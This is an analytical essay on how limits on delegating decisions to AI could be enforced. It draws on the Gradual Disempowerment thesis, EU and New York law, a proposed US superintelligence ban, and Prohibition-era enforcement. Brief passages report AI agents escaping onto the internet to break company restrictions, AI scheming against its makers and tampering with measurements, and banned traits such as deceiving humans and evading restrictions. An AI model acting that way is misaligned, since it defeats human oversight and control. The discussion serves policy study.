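# Enforcing limits on the use of AI by millions of firms and people: surveillance, force and the concentration of power

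## What a limit on handing decisions to AI would have to stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of the work that once required a person's judgement, such as reading documents, comparing options, and recommending or carrying out a course of action. Delegation to AI means letting such a system make, or effectively settle, decisions that people used to make. A limit on delegation is a law or international agreement that keeps some of those decisions with people or lets AI make them only under stated conditions.

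A chain of shops might use an AI system to set the price of each item every night from sales, stock and rivals' prices. It might also use AI to rank three hundred job applicants, of whom a manager interviews the top five. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the AI system's ranking alone eliminated the other 295. Similarly, a public agency that pays disability benefits might use an AI system to read each claim and recommend approval or refusal. A caseworker formally decides every claim but, with eighty files a day, has about six minutes for each and seldom departs from the recommendation.

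Nothing has to go wrong in either place. Prices may be lower and claims may be processed faster. The argument for a limit depends on what happens when most firms and agencies do the same.

### Losing influence while every AI obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes that case most fully. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover or an AI system that seeks power.

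They first ask why large institutions serve people even as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but they think the larger part is that institutions depend on people. Governments need workers to tax, and soldiers and clerks to carry out orders. Firms need employees, and customers who earn wages. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content. That reason is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, where the government does not rely on its citizens' taxes and so has less need to listen to them. If AI takes over the work, institutions will no longer depend on people in this way, and voting and consumer choice will lose much of their force.

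The benefits agency is a small-scale example of the mechanism. Caseworkers who think a rule is cruel can read it generously, complain to a newspaper or resign, so a minister who wants a harsh policy has to take their resistance into account. An AI system that does as the ministry asks removes that obstacle.

Better-behaved AI is therefore not an obvious remedy. Much technical safety research aims at intent alignment, in which an AI system tries to do what its user or operator wants. The pricing system and the claims system are both intent-aligned. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even while each system follows its own instructions.

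Firms and states both have good reasons to delegate more to AI. An AI system makes decisions faster than a person, and a firm can copy it for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. A state's leaders fear falling behind rival states, and they may like AI officials that never build a power base of their own. These gains reinforce each other, because a company that grows rich by automating can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits.

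This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison. Nobody has measured how much influence people have lost so far, and the data for the measures the paper proposes, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, still have to be collected. The economic effects looked small at the start of 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Some critics also think it more likely that a few people will end up with the power that the rest lose. That would change who gains from delegation, but firms would still have much the same reasons to delegate.

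### Why each firm delegates anyway

A table for two competing firms shows the trap, using illustrative numbers. Each firm starts with 10 points, which stand for everything its owners and staff care about, including profit. If only one firm delegates, it takes 4 points of business from the other. Each act of delegation also removes 2 points from each firm, as its share of the general loss of human influence.

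| | Firm B keeps people in charge | Firm B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps people in charge** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| **Firm A delegates to AI** | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B keeps people in charge, A gets 12 points by delegating and 10 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 6 by delegating and 4 by holding back. A gets 2 more points by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 6 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

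The problem gets worse with more firms, because each bears less of the harm it causes. If one firm's delegation still does 4 points of harm in total, spread evenly over N firms, that firm bears only 4/N points and gains 4 − 4/N by delegating. That is 2 points with two firms and 3.996 with a thousand. If all thousand delegate, each still ends up with 6.

Two firms that can watch each other for years may not need an inspector to keep an agreement limiting delegation to AI, because if one breaks it, the other can respond by delegating too. A thousand firms cannot monitor one another this way, and a promise does not change what each gains by delegating. Only an expected penalty larger than that gain will change their choice.

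The table doesn't account for the fact that delegation can create value as well as move it between firms. If delegation added more than 4 points to every firm, universal delegation would leave them all better off and the case for a limit would fail, at least on these numbers. If it added 3, a limit would still be worth having, but the temptation to break it would be 3 points larger. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the more value their proposed restrictions give up, the stronger the incentive to get round them. They expect restrictions on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work much less well if some countries stay out.

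### Would aligned AI make agreement easier?

A hopeful reply is that if every person and firm had a capable, intent-aligned AI adviser, the advisers could foresee the trap and negotiate a way out. One critic argued roughly this in the online discussion that followed the paper. People would ask their AI systems where an arrangement was heading, and shareholders and voters who learned that they would lose control would refuse it out of self-interest.

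One of the paper's co-authors doubted that this would be enough, because even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve the most important collective action problems. He said he was not certain, and that the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once. He gave the example of small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also compete to be the first to commit to positions they cannot abandon, or a weaker state might reject a complicated deal for fear that its terms would later strip it of power.

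In a further exchange, a defender of the paper imagined two rival teams of humans and AI. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and the other gives the same order but adds that the humans must stay in charge. He expected the unconstrained team to win. The critic asked why only one team should survive, and suggested that keeping humans in charge might set the careful team back only once, after which it would keep pace. Many actors could restrain themselves without an enforcer if the setback happened only once, but not if it recurred every week.

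Another commentator expected that it would be relatively easy to set up an AI "police" that kept gross lying and tampering with measurements by AI systems at a low level. He compared this to lying by companies, which still happens sometimes, but which the law forbids and enough people want stopped that somebody enforces the law. He was not very confident, and put the chance that AI systems able to replace humans would scheme against their makers at perhaps 20%. His police would also enforce a narrower rule than a limit on delegation. A lie usually has a victim who wants it exposed, but when a shop lets AI set its prices, the owner is pleased and the customer may never know. Still, AI systems that reliably refused to falsify records would make any inspector's job easier.

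The payoff table suggests that the hope is only partly sound. With no agreement in force, an honest, aligned adviser should tell firm A to delegate. The same adviser could quickly draft a treaty and spot the loopholes in the other side's version, which should make bargaining easier, but someone would still have to check that the parties comply. And the race will continue if half of the decision-makers let their advisers negotiate a halt while the other half think the idea is stupid.

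### Millions of actors instead of a handful

A limit would already bind a large number of parties. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US businesses used AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Census Bureau data charted in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. Small firms use AI too. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent Census surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for firms with one to four. Because small firms far outnumber large ones, an enforcer who looked only at big companies would miss most of the firms that use AI.

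Other counts are much higher. Yotzov and colleagues put active use at 69% of firms in their four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census numbers with two others. Among US businesses in the payments company Ramp's sample, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation used AI regularly. The counts differ because they cover different populations and measure different things. Payment records, for example, leave out free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

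Worldwide, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). OpenAI also has 2.5 million business customers, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's developer day.

These figures measure the use of AI, not the delegation of decisions to it, and most use may be harmless to human influence. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 66% of the firms that used AI relied on it only to help people with their tasks. Since 18% of all firms used AI at the time, roughly 6% of all firms went further. But some AI described as help may make decisions in practice. The caseworker with eighty files a day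 could honestly call the claims system an aid even if she approved nearly everything it recommended.

Employers do not always know what their staff do with AI, either. The same working paper found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms that said they used AI employed about 32% of workers, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. These figures come from different surveys, so the gap is only suggestive.

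People are starting to hand decisions to AI in their private lives too. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes personal agents, called "dots", that take on "ongoing responsibilities". A dot might notice that a television its owner bought has dropped in price, read the shop's refund policy and start a claim once the owner approves. It is hard to say whether the owner or the dot decided to seek the refund, and a strict rule would have to settle that question for a very large number of households.

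Most proposals for controlling AI focus on the few laboratories that build the most capable models. Those laboratories are easier to monitor than decisions handed to AI, because training such a model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and an inspectorate could keep staff at every site. Handing a decision to AI in breach of a limit needs no special equipment. The model that lawfully drafts a firm's letters can also rank its job applicants, and whether that breaks the rule depends on what the manager does with the ranking. Even a complete halt to new training would leave existing models in use, including for the decisions people have already handed over.

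### The dilemma for an enforcer

A limit will break down if nobody checks that firms obey it. A firm that obeys while its rival does not gets 4 points, and the rival gets 12. The obedient firm will either copy the rival or lose its business to it, and the most scrupulous firms will lose theirs first.

Checking everyone would take a large number of inspectors. Suppose, as an illustration, that one inspector can visit 200 sites a year. Visiting each of OpenAI's 2.5 million business customers once a year would take 12,500 inspectors, which a group of large states could afford, but visiting each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would take 6 million. A visit would also reveal little about whether a person or an AI had settled a past decision. To learn that, an inspector would need the messages, the drafts and the records of what the person asked the AI, which would show how people think and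 work.

A government will not hire 6 million inspectors to read private conversations, so it will be tempted to have AI read them. The state would then hold detailed records on most of its citizens and need few people to run the system. Kulveit and colleagues count the ability of human police and soldiers to refuse orders among the checks that keep governments responsive to their people. Automated inspection would be meant to protect human influence, but it would weaken this check and might concentrate power faster than the delegation it was supposed to stop.

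The severity of the dilemma depends on how much checking a limit needs. A firm will be deterred if it expects to lose more from breaking the rule than it gains, so an inspector does not have to see every breach. In the two-firm table the gain is 2 points, so a one-in-ten chance of a penalty worth more than 20 points would be enough, provided that the inspector can tell a breach from lawful use.

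## Writing a rule that an inspector can check

What a rule forbids largely determines whether an inspector can tell a breach from lawful use. A legislature that wants to limit delegation to AI could ban certain automated decisions, such as refusing a loan, or require a person to approve each one. It could cap the share of a firm's decisions or spending that goes to AI. It could also limit how capable AI models may be instead of restricting their users.

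| Rule | What an inspector has to see | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain automated decisions | How each decision came about, and whether a person made it | Add a person who changes nothing |
| Required human sign-off | A name and a time beside each decision | Approve everything |
| Cap on AI's share of decisions or spending | A full count of decisions, or the accounts | Count trivial human decisions, or buy cheap AI |
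| Cap on model capability | The developer's test results and training records | Delegate to a permitted model |

A sign-off rule is the easiest of these to check, but also the easiest to obey without changing anything. Suppose a new law requires a person to approve every refusal at the benefits agency, where each caseworker handles eighty files a day. The agency adds a button to its software that records the caseworker's name and the time. A year later, an inspector finds a name beside every refusal, but the record would look the same whether the caseworker weighed each file for six minutes or pressed the button every six minutes while doing something else.

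An inspector could plant some files with plainly wrong AI recommendations and see how many the caseworker catches. The law would then have to require a level of performance as well as a signature, and give inspectors the power to insert false claims. Planting files would work better than counting how often she departs from the system's recommendations, though a count could reveal a caseworker who accepts them all. If a careful caseworker would disagree on 5% of files, for example, she would overturn about 20 of the 400 she sees in a week, and the chance of her overturning none would be about one in a billion. But nobody knows the right percentage in advance, since a very accurate system needs few corrections, and a caseworker who hears about the count can overturn 20 files at random.

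A cap on AI's share of decisions needs a rule for what counts as one decision. A shop that resets 10,000 prices overnight could be said to have made one decision or 10,000, and a firm near its limit could lower AI's share by adding trivial human decisions, such as which stationery to order. Spending is easier to check because firms already keep accounts, but it is a poor measure of influence. Suppose a firm pays twenty clerks a total of $1 million a year and replaces ten of them with AI that costs $5,000 a year. AI now does half the work but accounts for about 1% of the spending.

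An inspector enforcing a capability cap would have to do none of this, but the cap would miss most of the problem, since models well under any likely cap can already rank applicants and assess claims. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal rules come to miss their purpose, discusses "frontier AI" and "compute thresholds" as examples of stand-ins that lawmakers use for what they care about. The stand-ins that are easiest to inspect are often the least closely tied to the decisions that a limit on delegation is meant to protect.

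### How existing laws have fared

The European Union has banned certain automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" had long worried lawyers, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers. Read literally, it would let a firm avoid the ban by putting one person at the end of the process. Data protection authorities tried to close that gap with guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

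The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant based on a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in National Law Review). According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also said that the opposite ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no obligation to the applicant.

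This test is better for an inspector than a search for signatures, because lending files show what lenders do with a score. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, it is drawing strongly on that score. But the court set no figure, so a lender that refuses 70 of 100 can't be sure whether it is drawing strongly on the score. The court also left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

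Article 22 would be too narrow as a general limit on delegation even if every firm obeyed it. It protects the person a decision affects, and that person can consent to the decision being automated. The harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe falls on everyone, so one borrower's consent does not remove it. The article also does not normally cover a shop that lets AI set the same prices for every customer.

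The ban may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something looser. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but negotiations on the GDPR continued in July 2026.

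The EU's AI Act takes the sign-off idea further. For "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, it requires developers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. Firms and agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An inspector could check the training records and whether the overseer has the power to override the system, but would have trouble showing that a trained, authorised caseworker had exercised any judgement on a particular file.

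No inspector has yet had to check compliance with the AI Act's high-risk duties. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* explains, but amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission had proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) argues that the changes weakened the Act before key safeguards fully applied.

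New York City's Local Law 144, a lighter rule that the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion.

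Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The paper uses "null compliance" to describe a situation in which missing documents don't show whether an employer broke the law. The employer may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that its tool did not count, because employers judge for themselves how much weight their managers give to the ranking. An employer whose audit looks bad also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

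The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, as might be expected when rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. The law's drafting and weak enforcement together explain this record. If the city had required every employer to declare whether it used a ranking tool, and for what, inspectors would at least have had a statement to check.

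### A broad ban: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader prohibition in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). The bill would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, a capability cap backed by prison sentences. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

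An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference matters because OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Under either wording, someone would have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert.

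The bill bans superintelligence and also any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, also lists the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, even inside a company.

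The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced systems, which a summary of the bill defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter, and would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

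Sanders and Casar's main reason for the ban is that developers are losing control of their own systems. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point to an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also argue that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but have done little to back up the promise. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

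The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes the ban outright. ITIF (2026) argues that it would give up already tangible medical and economic benefits to avoid mostly speculative risks, and that China would carry on regardless. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but it does not delay the American ban until they are reached. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worries, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

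Schlangen objects to the bill's drafting, and these objections matter more to an inspector. The sponsors said in their press material that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories already run, although Casar said that it would not pause all AI. The word "possess", read literally, could also cover anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of a model with one listed trait. The rule would then apply to a very large number of computer owners, not just a few laboratories.

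Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a developer could go to prison without having meant to build a banned system. There is a fair argument for covering recklessness, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and a law that required intent would reward those who avoided finding out. But developers can knowingly disregard a risk only if they have some idea which systems are banned, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence gives them little guidance.

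*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, calls for stricter liability than the bill does, and for much more precise rules. It argues that a ban on whatever might cause human extinction would be useless because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. It proposes that the law forbid measurable precursors instead, and hold developers liable even if they were not careless. Its model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km.

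The nuclear comparison is helpful but slightly too simple. The plutonium and uranium figures are approximate amounts that inspectors use to decide how large a diversion they must be able to detect, and the missile figure comes from an export-control arrangement. These figures also describe things that a person can weigh or measure and that inspection does not change, while an AI model's ability to deceive depends on how testers prompt it and what other software it can use. A workable precursor rule would therefore have to name the test, the conditions and the score that counts as a failure. The bill's figure of 10^25 operations is closer to this standard than any of the traits the bill lists, though it measures the computation that went into a model rather than what the model can do.

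As a limit on delegation, the bill is both too broad and too narrow. It could make it a crime for a researcher to keep a model with a listed trait, yet the benefits agency could keep using a weaker model to decide every claim. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself, which would be easier to defend but would not cover the agency either.

### How much cheating can an agreement bear?

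No rule will catch every violator, so the designer of a rule needs to know how many violators an agreement can have before it fails. A simple model, in which all the numbers are illustrative, gives a rough answer.

Suppose violators hold 1% of a market, so the ratio of their share to that of compliant firms is 1 to 99. Suppose also that delegating to AI gives violators an advantage *a*, which multiplies this ratio by 1 + *a* each year. After *t* years the ratio is (1 + *a*)^*t* / 99. Violators hold half the market when it reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1 + *a*) years.

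Suppose that each year, after the violators have grown, inspectors make a share *r* of them comply. While violators are few, this multiplies their odds by about 1 − *r*. The odds stay level if (1 + *a*)(1 − *r*) = 1, which gives *r* = *a*/(1 + *a*).

| Yearly advantage from cheating (*a*) | Years until violators hold half the market, without enforcement | Share of violators to convert each year (*r*) |
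|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 5% |
| 20% | 25 | 17% |
| 50% | 11 | 33% |
| 100% | 7 | 50% |

An agreement can thus last a long time despite a little cheating if cheating brings only a modest advantage. With a 50% advantage, the agreement lasts about a decade unless inspectors bring a third of all violators into compliance every year.

Enforcement takes much less work if it starts early. In a market of 100,000 equal firms with *a* at 20%, inspectors have to convert about 200 firms a year to hold violators at 1% of the market. If they wait until violators hold half the market, they have to convert about 4,500 a year to keep them there. Slow enforcement still helps if conversions rise with the number of violators. If inspectors convert 10% of violators each year, violators grow to 40% of the market, where conversions balance new violations. By then inspectors are converting more than 4,400 firms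 a year, up from about 120 at the start. If they can never convert more than about 120 a year, violators end up with almost the whole market.

In the model, the advantage stays the same every year. It could be close to zero in many trades today, since most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on productivity. It could also rise as AI improves. If keeping people in charge sets a firm back only once rather than every year, as one critic of Kulveit and colleagues suggested, violators with a 50% advantage would go from 1% of the market to 1.5% and stay there.

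Other assumptions could be wrong in ways that make enforcement harder or easier. Compliant firms might copy a successful violator faster than it could win their customers, and converted firms might relapse when the inspector leaves. Foreign competitors not bound by the rule might enter the market. But a few well-publicised penalties might deter firms that no inspector ever visits, and some customers may pay extra for human judgement. Market share is also a crude measure of influence, since a single finance ministry that secretly hands its budget to AI could matter more than a thousand shops.

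The wording of the rule limits how high *r* can go. If inspectors visit every violator every year but can prove a breach in only one case in ten, they convert at most 10%, and violators will spread if their advantage is more than about 11%. New York's rate would be even lower if all 17 of the state auditors' potential cases were real, because the city's department would have found only about one breach in 17 among the companies it reviewed. At that rate, even reviewing every firm every year would stop violators from spreading only if their advantage from cheating was no more than about 6%.

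## What alcohol prohibition and the drug war show about policing private conduct

Governments have a century of experience in trying to stop conduct that is common, mostly private and wanted by both buyer and seller. A drinker has no reason to report his bootlegger, just as a firm that lets AI make its decisions has no reason to report the company that supplies the AI. The United States banned the trade in alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Its "war on drugs" dates from 1971, when President Richard Nixon called drug abuse public enemy number one. Both campaigns provide real figures for how many violators an enforcer can reach in a year, which the market-share model could only assume.

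### What Prohibition banned and what it allowed

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting intoxicating liquor for drinking. Congress implemented it with the Volstead Act (formally the National Prohibition Act), which counted any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. Neither made drinking itself a crime.

Alcohol had too many other uses to ban completely. Licensed distilleries kept making it for industry, usually with added chemicals that made it unfit to drink. Doctors could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days, and churches could use wine in their services. Breweries could sell a near-beer called cereal beverage, which they made by brewing ordinary beer and removing the alcohol.

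Under Prohibition, households could make "non-intoxicating" cider and fruit juice. Some courts held that the 0.5% alcohol limit did not apply to these drinks, so a jury would have had to decide whether each family's wine was intoxicating. The Wickersham Commission, appointed by President Herbert Hoover, concluded in its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) that this made it impractical to enforce the law against home winemaking.

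The exemptions also made violations easier to hide. Workers at a near-beer plant could fill kegs from a tank of real beer before anyone removed the alcohol. Licensed plants had to admit inspectors, but if the government revoked a plant's licence, the owner could claim to have changed business, and inspectors then needed a search warrant. They could hardly gather the evidence for a warrant without going inside. A limit on delegation would have the same weakness if only registered users of AI had to open their records.

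### How much less people drank

Nobody kept sales figures for the illegal trade, so economists have to infer how much people drank from the effects of drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years.

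These measures have flaws. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, drop soon after drinking does, because a damaged liver can partly recover. When drinking rises, the extra deaths may take years to appear. Death records could therefore show the initial fall in drinking but miss part of the later rise. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strict the police are as well as on how much people drink.

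Comparing drinking before and after 1920 does not isolate the effect of national Prohibition, because twenty-six states already had prohibition laws when Congress debated the amendment in 1917, and Congress restricted distilling and brewing during the First World War. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used state death rates to separate these influences and found that national Prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10–20%, while the state bans had very little effect. But national Prohibition reached every state at once, so there was no state without it to use as a comparison.

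Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, had reached a less favourable result, finding that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested that drinkers may not respond much to price, or that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. Illegal sellers may also have kept prices down because they could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. Miron worked on all three papers, so their different results probably reflect weak data more than disagreement between opposing groups of researchers.

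Prohibition probably reduced drinking a lot at first and by a smaller, uncertain amount later. Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank almost the same amount just after repeal as in the last years before it, which suggests that the law was no longer reducing consumption much. The Depression complicates this inference because people had less money to spend on drink.

Prohibition also changed what people drank. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, a libertarian critique, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%. Enforcement made spirits cheaper relative to beer because avoiding detection was the largest cost of selling illegal drink, and a barrel of beer is harder to hide than a few bottles of whisky.

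Defenders of Prohibition have a reasonable case. Fewer people died of cirrhosis, the saloons closed, and consumption in the later years was still about a third below its level before Prohibition. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues that later, partial prohibitions brought substantial health benefits with acceptable social harm and little enforcement. That argument supports a ban on part of a trade better than an attempt to enforce one in every home.

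### Agents, bribes and penalties

In 1930 the federal Prohibition service had 2,836 enforcement staff, about one for every 43,000 Americans. The Wickersham Commission, in its chapter on staffing, *The Bureau of Prohibition Act, 1927*, counted 17,972 appointments to the service since 1920 and 1,604 dismissals for bribery, extortion, theft and other misconduct, or about one dismissal for every eleven appointments. The commission warned that nobody knew how many corrupt officers had escaped notice.

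Prohibition agents handled cases involving far more money than they earned. A new agent earned $2,300 a year in 1930. One Seattle bootlegging ring sold $176,000 worth of liquor in a bad month, enough to pay 76 new agents for a year. Its manager promised money to the local police. In 1927 Congress put the service under civil service rules, and 59% of the serving staff who took the new exam failed it. Dismissals for misconduct fell from 197 in 1928 to 85 in 1930 while the service grew, so better recruitment probably helped reduce corruption.

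Bootleggers treated seizures and arrests as a business expense. Smugglers at sea could make a profit even if the Coast Guard stopped four boatloads in five, according to the Wickersham Commission's *Enforcement* chapter. Owners of illegal distilleries, who seldom faced court themselves, paid their workers' fines, supported the families of those in prison and rehired the workers on release.

Federal agents seized six times as many stills in 1929 as in 1913. The commission did not take this as proof of success, because the increase could equally have come from more distilling. An AI inspectorate that reported the number of fines it issued would face the same problem. The number could rise because inspectors had improved or because more firms were cheating.

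The courts could not keep up. Federal liquor prosecutions increased sevenfold in the first five years of Prohibition, and prosecutors in busy cities began to offer light penalties to defendants who pleaded guilty to minor offences. In 1929 Congress passed the Increased Penalties Act, which raised the maximum sentence for making or selling liquor to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Prosecutors kept bargaining, and in the year to June 1930 more than eight-ninths of liquor convictions came from guilty pleas. Federal courts overall sent 41.4% of those they convicted to prison or jail, but in three congested urban districts the figure was between 3.9% and 6.3%. A bootlegger in one of those districts had little reason to fear a five-year sentence. The figures show that a maximum penalty means little when courts lack the time to impose it, though one year of data can't establish how the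 Act affected the liquor trade.

Enforcement was also uneven. Agents could close an illegal bar more easily than a large hotel with influential owners, and they could stop beer sales to workers more easily than drinking by the wealthy in their homes and clubs. The Wickersham Commission thought this unfairness, along with agents' careless searches and shootings, turned many normally law-abiding people against the law.

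Some of those people had supported the amendment because they wanted to close the saloons. Once the saloons had closed, they saw no reason for the state to interfere with a glass of wine at home. The Wickersham Commission nonetheless opposed repeal, and Hoover (1931) praised its report to Congress for recognising the gains. But the commission also wrote that if violations keep growing after a decade of vigorous enforcement and enormous numbers of convictions, one has to ask whether the law is enforceable at all. The country repealed the amendment in 1933.

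### A few plants and millions of kitchens

Enforcement worked best where a few firms handled the supply. By 1930 fewer than thirty companies, with about fifty plants, held permits to make industrial alcohol. The government set a quota for each plant, required locks on every outlet and posted an officer to watch the work. Some alcohol still reached the illegal market, mostly through diversion after it had left the distillery. The director of Prohibition put the loss at 9 million gallons in the year to June 1930, but the Wickersham Commission thought that diversion had been much worse in 1926.

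Policing the licensed breweries was also feasible. In a statement reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, Commissioner Monte Lemann counted 207 permits nationwide and estimated that each brewery needed four inspectors. That comes to about 830 people, which would have been a large addition to the service.

The government could not station inspectors in every home. Home brewers and distillers needed only simple equipment and ingredients that any shop could sell, and searches of their homes caused more anger than any other kind of enforcement. The commission accepted that the government had little choice but to give up serious enforcement in homes, although this nullified part of the law. It hoped that education would persuade people to drink less.

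Enforcement on one route also moved the trade to another. When federal agencies began to work together at Detroit, smuggling across the river there fell, but it rose by more at other points along the same border.

### Wiretaps and the growth of federal power

Neither party to a liquor sale would complain, so agents needed other ways to detect sales. In Seattle, Roy Olmstead managed the city's big bootlegging ring, which employed at least fifty people, used two seagoing ships and took telephone orders at a central office. Federal agents tapped eight telephones for nearly five months without a warrant, although wiretapping was a crime under Washington State law. Their notes filled 775 typed pages.

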